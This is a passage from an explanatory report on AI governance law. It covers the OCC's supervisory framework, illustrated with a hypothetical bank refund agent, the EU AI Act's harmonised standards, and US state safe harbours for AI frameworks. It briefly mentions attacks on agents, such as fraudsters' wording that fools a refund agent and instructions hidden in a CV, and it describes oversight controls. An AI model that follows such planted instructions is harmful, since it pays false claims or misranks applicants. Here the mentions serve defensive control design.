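The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. A hypothetical national bank illustrates how they apply. The bank has $5 billion in assets and receives 2,000 reports of unauthorised debit card payments a month. It builds an agent that reads each report, checks the account, and either refunds the customer or refuses the claim.

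| Pillar | Components | What an examiner could ask about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which refunds may it make, and what is it forbidden to do? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a customer whose valid claim it refuses? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops it from refunding a false claim? |
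| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for its decisions, and what does that person see? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who handles claims when it is switched off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | How does the bank know that the controls still work? |

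Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions are illustrations, but they follow the OCC's descriptions of the pillars.

Several components of the OCC's framework suit agents better than the general frameworks do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises each one. Under the purpose component, a bank may document who or what can start the agent, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This is much more useful for an agent than a one-sentence statement of purpose. The resilience component also covers outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as a customer's assistant that files a claim.

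### Sorting an agent into a risk tier

The last part of the framework gives an example method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The ranking may depend on the potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

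Morrison Foerster lists the factors a bank could consider. The table applies them to two versions of the refund agent, both built on the same foundation model.

| Factor | The agent recommends a decision | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences for customers and the bank | An employee may follow a bad recommendation | A customer loses money, or the bank pays a false claim |
| Reversibility | An employee can discard the recommendation | The bank can correct a refusal, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment |
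| Autonomy | An employee makes every decision | The agent acts, and employees can intervene |
| Permissions | Read accounts | Read accounts, pay refunds and send letters |
| Connections to other systems | Case files | Payment, card and fraud systems |
| Data sensitivity | Customers' financial records | The same |
| Explainability and origin | A rented model whose reasons may be unreliable | The same |

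The version that decides belongs in a higher tier because it has more authority and its errors reach customers directly. The TrustX method from Liu and colleagues would put both versions in its top tier because both handle regulated data. The OCC's approach is more useful for choosing between the two designs, but TrustX is harder to manipulate because a bank cannot lower the tier by adding an employee who approves everything without reading it.

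### Matching controls to the tier

For uses with more serious consequences, the OCC suggests, but does not require, tighter limits on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failures. TrustX lists more concrete measures, with documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight in the lowest tier, then limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring in the middle tier.

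For the version that only recommends, the bank could keep logs, test a sample of recommendations and check how often employees disagree with them, but the version that decides needs more controls than these.

*Limits on autonomy.* The bank caps each refund the agent can issue at $500 and sends larger claims to an employee. It also caps the agent's daily total at $20,000, well above the usual $8,000. If fraudsters found wording that fooled the agent and filed 400 false claims for $500 each overnight, the agent would stop after paying at most $20,000 instead of paying the full $200,000.

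The OCC distinguishes two forms of human oversight: a *human in the loop*, who approves an action before it happens, and a *human on the loop*, who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The bank could require approval for refusals and monitoring for refunds. If the agent proposes to refuse 400 claims a month and an employee spends six minutes on each, the reviews take a manageable 40 hours. The bank could delay each refund by two hours so that an employee who sees an alert can still stop the payment.

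Independent validation means that staff who did not build the agent test it before launch and again when the model changes. Monitoring should cover rare, serious failures as well as average performance. An agent that handles 99% of claims correctly could still refuse nearly every claim from customers who write in Spanish, if those customers file few of the claims.

The bank prepares for failures by practising suspending the agent and keeping enough trained employees to process urgent claims by hand. If it has moved all those employees to other work, switching the agent off will leave customers waiting.

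The bank should also change its classification if the controls change. If it later saves 40 hours a month by dropping the review of refusals, it has given the agent more authority, even though the model is the same.

### What an examiner can do when a bank falls short

None of these documents is law.

| Document | Legal force | If a bank does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury framework | Voluntary | No penalty |
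| OCC framework | A resource for OCC examiners; it sets no expectations for banks | No penalty; the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance without enforceable standards | No supervisory criticism for that reason alone |
| SR 11-7 | None since its replacement in April 2026 | No consequence |

When the OCC issued its framework, it stressed that banks must still obey the law and operate safely and soundly, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). SR 26-2 contains a similar warning that the agencies may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Some state AI laws also bind banks.

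An examiner usually begins by asking for records and explanations. A serious problem can lead to a *Matter Requiring Attention*, a formal finding that the bank's management must address. The agency can also take enforcement action, such as a fine or an order to change a practice.

In 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on these formal findings. In its announcement, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC said the rule aims to focus attention on the most significant risks and violations. The agencies' October 2025 proposal would have reserved formal findings mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and for violations of banking-related law.

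Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 40 claims a month, worth $150 each. Customers lose $72,000 a year, too little to threaten a bank with $5 billion in assets. An examiner would therefore struggle to call the agent a danger to the bank's finances, no matter how many of the OCC's suggested controls were missing.

The examiner would have a stronger case under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, which requires a bank to investigate such reports and correct errors within set deadlines. If the agent refused claims without a proper investigation, the bank broke that rule and cannot blame the agent. The examiner could then use the lack of tests and approval records to show why the violations happened and what the bank must fix.

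## Does following a standard satisfy the EU AI Act?

Following a standard can satisfy part of the AI Act, but only if the standard is harmonised. As of 21 October 2026, the EU had one harmonised standard for the Act, covering quality management. A company that follows it must still show in other ways that its system meets the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a programme based on the NIST framework creates no presumption of conformity, although a company can reuse much of the evidence from either.

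### How a standard gets its legal effect

The European Commission explained the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and revised the request in June 2025.
2. Experts in JTC 21, the joint committee of the two organisations, write the draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not draft or vote. The public can comment before the national standards bodies vote.
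3. Commission staff check whether the finished standard meets the request and gives the protection that the Act requires.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, a provider that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The third step is demanding because, under the Commission's checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. The NIST framework would fail the first criterion because NIST deliberately leaves the choice of methods and limits to each organisation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of technical detail and how they fitted together.

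After a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the presumption is worth

Companies that rely on harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but an authority can rebut that presumption. The Commission's reply therefore goes too far in describing them as "automatically deemed compliant".

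Suppose a German authority doubts that the hiring company properly controls changes to its agent. If the company wrote its own procedure, it has to explain why that procedure satisfies the Act, but if it followed a harmonised standard on the subject, the authority has to show what is wrong. The authority might find that the company did not follow the standard, for example because an engineer switched to a new model in March without the required tests. It might also conclude that the standard itself falls short of the law.

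The presumption of conformity matters most in disputes like this one. The Act lets providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the agent before launch.

The European Commission's revised request also limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Following a cybersecurity standard would therefore be no defence against a complaint about unfair rankings. Under Article 82, authorities can demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

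No standard can make a banned practice lawful either. If the hiring company added video interviews and had its agent infer candidates' emotions, it would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission also applies to recruitment.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. It is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission published the standard's reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

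JTC 21 designed EN 18286 to cover Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It is unclear whether following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with that article. The Commission's revised request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system, whereas Article 17 places a duty on the provider. But the Commission evidently thinks a standard can give a presumption for Article 17 too, since it considered ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 in a dispute should still ask a lawyer how the amended Act and the implementing decision treat this question.

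The other standards were still under development on 21 October, according to European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the law's timetable.

| Subject | Article of the Act | What it means for the hiring agent | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Written procedures for building, testing, changing and monitoring the agent | EN 18286:2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks to applicants throughout the agent's life | In development |
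| Data | 10 | Relevant, representative data, and checks for bias | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | Recruiters who can understand, overrule and stop the agent | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Protection against attacks, such as instructions hidden in a CV | In development |

The only finished standard covers the subject that affects the applicant least directly. The hiring company could learn how to prevent unfair rankings from the standards on risk, data and oversight, but those are not finished.

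Until the standards are available, the company has to work out how to meet each article and record why its approach is sufficient. The Act also lets the Commission write *common specifications*, which give a similar presumption of conformity. In February, the Commission said it was not planning any but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

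### The postponed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
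|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

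The recruitment rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, so the hiring company has 16 extra months to comply. But the Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act that day, including its new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

Launching before December 2027 may not exempt the company's agent for long. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The model's developer may retire the version the agent uses within months, and replacing it could count as a significant change.

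### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework give no presumption

The formal reason is that neither document is a harmonised standard. The NIST framework isn't a standard, and the Commission has not published a reference to ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act.

The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 on substantive grounds, because it found "foundational differences" between the two documents' concepts of risk and between the purposes of their management systems.

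| | Whose risks count | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks to the organisation's own AI objectives, with a separate assessment of effects on people and society | The organisation's management |
| NIST framework | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment | The organisation, within any limits set by law |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider at first, but authorities and courts can disagree |

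The hiring company's chief executive accepted that about 50 applicants a year would miss an interview because of the agent's mistakes. Unlike an ISO auditor, an authority enforcing the AI Act could ask whether that limit is acceptable, given what those applicants lose. Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If better instructions would halve the number of misjudged applicants, the company could not keep the old ones just because the result was within its limit.

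Like the two frameworks, the Act sets no maximum number of wrongful rejections, but under the Act someone outside the company can overrule the company's judgement.

BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with what Article 17 requires. The last column applies its comparison to the hiring agent.

| Article 17 requirement | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers | What the hiring company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
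| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | A list of the legal requirements, with the evidence for each |
| Design and testing of each system | Requirements for the general process, with optional controls | Test results for this agent and this model version |
| Data management | Optional controls | A data procedure, even if it excluded those controls for its certificate |
| Monitoring after launch | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | A plan to track this agent's errors, for example through applicants' appeals |
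| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | A procedure for notifying the authority in time |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | A named person who answers their questions |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies decide they need another standard. Its main point is still sound, because ISO could not have written rules in 2023 for reporting incidents under a law the EU adopted in 2024.

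Most of the company's work is still useful. Its inventory, list of tools and permissions, logs and supplier contracts can go into the technical documentation that the Act requires. The analyst's 3,000 trials are evidence of accuracy, and the comparison between women and men is evidence about bias. The authority would judge this evidence on its merits and would not have to presume that the company had run enough trials or compared the right groups.

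For the risks to applicants, the company should start from its impact assessment, because its ISO risk assessment deals mainly with its own objectives.

### Who has which duties for the hiring agent?

The agent is a high-risk system. The European Commission's explanatory web page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as the agent does when it evaluates candidates from their personal histories.

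| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: the company that builds the agent and puts it into service under its own name | Meet the requirements on risk, data, records, oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity; run a quality management system; assess conformity; register the agent; monitor it and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer: the employer that uses the agent | Follow the provider's instructions; assign competent people to oversee the agent; keep its logs for at least six months; tell applicants and staff representatives about it | 2 December 2027 |
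| Provider of the general-purpose model | Document the model; give the agent's builder the information it needs; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |

The hiring company built the agent for its own use, so it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. If it had bought a finished agent from a software firm, that firm would be the provider and the hiring company only the deployer.

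A deployer can take on a provider's duties under Article 25 by changing an AI system's purpose to a high-risk one. Suppose a company subscribes to a general office assistant that its supplier does not offer for recruitment. If a recruiter uses the assistant to rank CVs and the company makes this its normal practice, the company would have to supply technical documentation for a product it did not design. The company should therefore have a rule on which systems staff may use for recruitment, and check that they follow it.

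Osmond and Jego argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes another company's open-weight model, adds the loop that turns it into an agent, and connects it to a live database. This is only partly right for the hiring agent. The company that added the loop and the database is the agent's provider, and the model's developer is the model's provider. But the Act doesn't settle who is at fault if the model and the software around it together cause the agent to do something unexpected. An authority could still hold the hiring company to its duties as provider, and the company might then try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract.

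The Act partly fills a gap in Singapore's guidance, which advises companies what to ask suppliers but doesn't require suppliers to answer. Under Article 53, a model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The developer can protect its trade secrets, and most free, open-source models are exempt. The hiring company could use this right to ask how the developer tested the model, but would probably still have to do its own testing on career breaks.

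From December 2027, the employer must also tell applicants that it uses the agent in decisions about them. If the agent contributed to an applicant's rejection and the rejection significantly affects them, they can ask for an explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act calls foundation models *general-purpose AI models*. Harmonised standards could give a presumption of conformity for these models too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for them. It instead refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

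The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale.

A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. One that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. Commitments under the Code can also count in a developer's favour when the Commission sets a fine. However, as the European Parliament note stresses, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory still has to defend its safety tests if the Commission doubts them.

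Signing also does not prevent scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had since questioned both about safety incidents.

One part of the Code, Commitment 8, concerns who at a developer is responsible for systemic risk. It is the subject of European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report that the EU published on 28 October. Developers have to assign four responsibilities:

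- *oversight*: supervising how the company manages systemic risk, for example through a committee of the board
- *ownership*: managing the risks of particular models, for example as head of research
- *support and monitoring*: helping the owners and checking their work, for example as chief risk officer
- *assurance*: independently examining whether the whole arrangement works, for example as head of internal audit

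The job titles are examples, and a small developer may arrange the work differently. The roles are separate because if the head of research is responsible for a model's risks and also judges whether her own tests were adequate, nobody is in a good position to stop a launch she wants.

The people with these responsibilities also need staff, money, information and computing power, and the developer has to promote a balanced attitude to risk. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because it finds that they most need clarification. It interprets the Code in light of its purpose and related law, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides priorities and a checklist. Developers will find these more practical than the Code's general wording.

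For the hiring company, a developer's signature on the Code is useful but limited evidence, because the safety chapter covers dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, not how a model ranks job applicants.

### Who writes the standards, and who can watch?

Harmonised standards help determine what the law means in practice, but private organisations write them. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not making the AI standards process open and accountable enough. It wanted the public to know the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, and to be able to read the committees' minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

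The complaint relies on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission replied that this public interest applies only once it has published a standard's reference, because a draft has no legal effect. By that reasoning, the public has been entitled to see EN 18286 since October, but not the drafts on risk management or human oversight. People can comment on those drafts during the public enquiry, but cannot see the earlier negotiations.

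In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC defended their rules, under which working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on the standards. They pointed out that every draft goes through a public enquiry, open to all interested parties through the national members. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Civil society also has some access. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that can comment in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation.

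The Commission answered the claim that industry dominates JTC 21 by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and a headcount does not show who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting. The platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

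The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. That is a good reason to allow experts with a commercial interest, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. If an expert from a recruitment software company helped write the standard on human oversight, disclosure would let readers take that into account.

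The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She published the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

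The suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations with their own rules. But most of the AI standards are unfinished, so if the two bodies disclosed the experts' employers now, applicants' groups and small companies could still use that information when they comment on the drafts.

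## Does following a framework protect a company under United States law?

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, and no federal AI statute protects a company for following NIST's framework or holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. State law offers slightly more. Texas has a defence that names a NIST document, but following that document is not enough to qualify. Colorado passed a broader protection in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect.

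A framework can have five different legal effects:

- *A defence to liability*: the state proves a violation, but the company avoids the penalty by showing that it met certain conditions.
- *A presumption of reasonable care*: the court assumes that the company was careful unless the other side proves otherwise.
- *A duty to disclose*: the company must publish how it uses standards, but can still choose undemanding ones.
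- *A condition of government purchasing*: an agency buys only from suppliers that promise to follow the framework.
- *Evidence*: a judge or jury considers the framework when deciding whether the company acted carefully, and decides how much weight it deserves.

Only a defence or a presumption counts as a *safe harbour*, a provision that reduces or removes liability for those who follow a named framework.

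### What does the Texas defence require?

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, an AI law in force since January 2026, bans a short list of uses. The ban that matters most to employers covers developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, for example by race, sex or age. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with more for each day a violation continues.

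A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" feedback, testing, state agencies' guidelines or "an internal review process". The framework matters only for the internal review, which counts only "if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI. Substantial compliance alone is therefore not enough, because the company must also have discovered the violation. A company that discovered it through testing or feedback does not need a framework.

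Suppose a regional manager adds a line to the hiring agent's instructions telling it to rank applicants over 50 lower. If the company finds the line in its monthly review of every change to the instructions, it can use the defence only if it also substantially complies with a framework. If the analyst finds the problem by changing the ages on test CVs, that counts as testing, and compliance with a framework doesn't matter. If nobody notices until the attorney general sues, even perfect compliance with the Profile provides no defence. A company could probably describe many internal reviews as tests, which makes the framework condition even less important.

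The legislature did not define "substantially complies", and the Profile sets no pass mark for its many suggested actions. Because the defence refers to the most recent version of the Profile, the requirements could change whenever NIST revises it. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as another recognised framework, but the act does not name it.

The defence also does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it could even cover a company that first learned of the violation from the attorney general's notice, since feedback may come from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred". A court would probably resist that reading, because it would give almost every defendant a defence.

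The right to cure a violation is more dependable. The attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. The company doesn't have to follow a framework to use this right, but good records make a cure easier. With a log of changes to the agent's instructions, the hiring company could learn within hours who added the line and which applicants it affected.

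Texas also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they follow a framework. The presumption may offer little protection, because the ban on discrimination depends on intent, and a company can use reasonable care and still discriminate intentionally.

### How Colorado removed its safe harbour

Colorado's 2024 act went much further. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, and the act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging whether that programme was reasonable.

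The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* contained two kinds of safe harbour. A developer that met its duties under the act and the attorney general's rules was presumed to have used reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise. A company also had a defence if it discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with a framework. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the framework could be NIST's, ISO/IEC 42001, another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general designated. The company had to prove that it met the conditions for this defence.

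This was a better design than the Texas defence, because the company had to fix the violation and follow a framework no matter how it found the problem. But no company used it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in April 2026 to challenge the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The act was due to take effect on 30 June, but Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

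On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new act leaves out mandatory risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, among other things, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also removes the framework defence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead requires notices, a way to correct personal data and a chance for human review. Complying with those duties is not a defence under any other law, so a company that complies can still lose a discrimination case.

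The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. On 8 October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. That suspension arose from the challenge to the 2024 act, so it may not cover the new one. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

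The attorney general must also adopt rules by that date. His office filed a draft on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The draft proposed standards for when AI materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Davis Polk writes that the act takes effect only if the attorney general finishes the rules in time, but the signed text contains no such condition. A company therefore has reason to prepare for January even if the rules are late.

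Enforcement may be lenient at first, because the letter accompanying the revised draft of 6 October promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties in its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. The Chamber is right that companies cannot plan around an undefined promise, although the act already gives most of them 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general considers a cure possible.

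### The laws for large model developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the most advanced foundation models. The main duties in these laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do not bind most companies that build applications on rented models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, follow and publish their own safety frameworks. Each developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not require developers to adopt NIST's framework or give them any protection for doing so. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for an annual independent audit that was in an earlier version of SB 53, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature by the Assembly Committee on Privacy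 and Consumer Protection.

| Law | Main duties start | Safety framework | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish it and explain how it uses standards | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish it | No annual audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Publish it and update it every year | Required every year from 2028 |

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any significant departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest in the report. The developer publishes a summary, while the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report.

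Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is hard because few exist for AI. In a letter quoted in the California analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing another audit bill and had an interest in making audits look premature, but AI auditing does lack agreed methods.

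The hiring company can read its model developer's published framework and, later, the Illinois audit summary. Both deal mainly with catastrophic risks, as does the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and the company would learn little from them about how the model ranks applicants.

### What California's SB 813 provides

SB 813 is broader because it covers audits of any AI system, including the hiring agent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary scheme, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

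California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require companies to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

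Earlier versions of the bill would have given companies much more protection. In the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification was first a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, then a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care, and finally only evidence. A late version would also have had the audit assess whether a system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability, but the final law's audit covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an SB 813 audit may therefore show little about the agent itself.

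### Could federal law override the states?

*Pre-emption* means that federal law displaces state law. A Trump administration executive order from December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pre-empt it, or a court block it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal AI bill that would require large frontier developers to have a federally licensed organisation verify their compliance twice a year. Companies should follow the state laws that apply to them unless Congress or a court intervenes. A state may also keep its law but enforce it less. In his signing statement, published with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott said that if federal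 law prohibits state enforcement, he will tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

### When the government is the customer

Federal purchasing rules can require a supplier to manage risk. Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office govern how agencies use and buy AI. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and arrange human oversight. They can pass related duties to suppliers through contracts. The memoranda do not make following NIST's framework or holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a general condition of sale, but an individual contract can.

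If the hiring company sold its agent to a federal agency, its test results and impact assessment would therefore help it win and perform the contract. But a July 2025 executive order also tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the company's tests for wrongful rejections would not show that its model meets those conditions.

### A framework as evidence

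In a negligence case, the injured person must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Suppose an AI agent controls the heating in an office building, turns it off during a frost and causes a burst pipe that floods the shop next door. The building's owner could use its tests and monitoring records to show that it took reasonable care. The shopkeeper could point out that NIST calls for systems to fail safely and that the owner never tested what would happen if the temperature sensor broke. A framework can therefore help either side, even if the owner never adopted it.

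Courts do not have to accept common practice as careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for sending out tugs without working radios, even though most owners did not supply radios. Working radios would have warned the crews of a storm. By the same reasoning, a court could find that an AI company should have taken a cheap, obvious precaution that no framework mentions.

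Negligence matters less for the hiring agent, because courts rarely award negligence damages for a purely financial loss such as a missed job. Rejected applicants would more likely sue for discrimination under Title VII. Careful documentation may help show that the employer did not intend to discriminate, but the employer still needs a job-related justification if its selection method disadvantages one group. California's employment regulations expressly treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence.

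The same records can hurt the company. If the analyst calculated a selection ratio of 0.67 in March and the company did nothing until October, the applicant's lawyer will use her report to show that the company knew about the disparity. The company should decide before each test who will act on a bad result and by when.

### Claiming compliance falsely

A company takes on a new legal risk when it advertises that it follows a framework. NIST's framework is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about it. The agency has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary framework for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

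The risk is greater in government contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false statement that matters to payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the hiring company promised a federal customer that a recruiter would review every rejection, but its managers knew that recruiters approved rejections in bulk, the company could face a claim under the Act even if no applicant sued.

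California's SB 53 also bans large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Texas can penalise a company that breaches its written statement about curing a violation.

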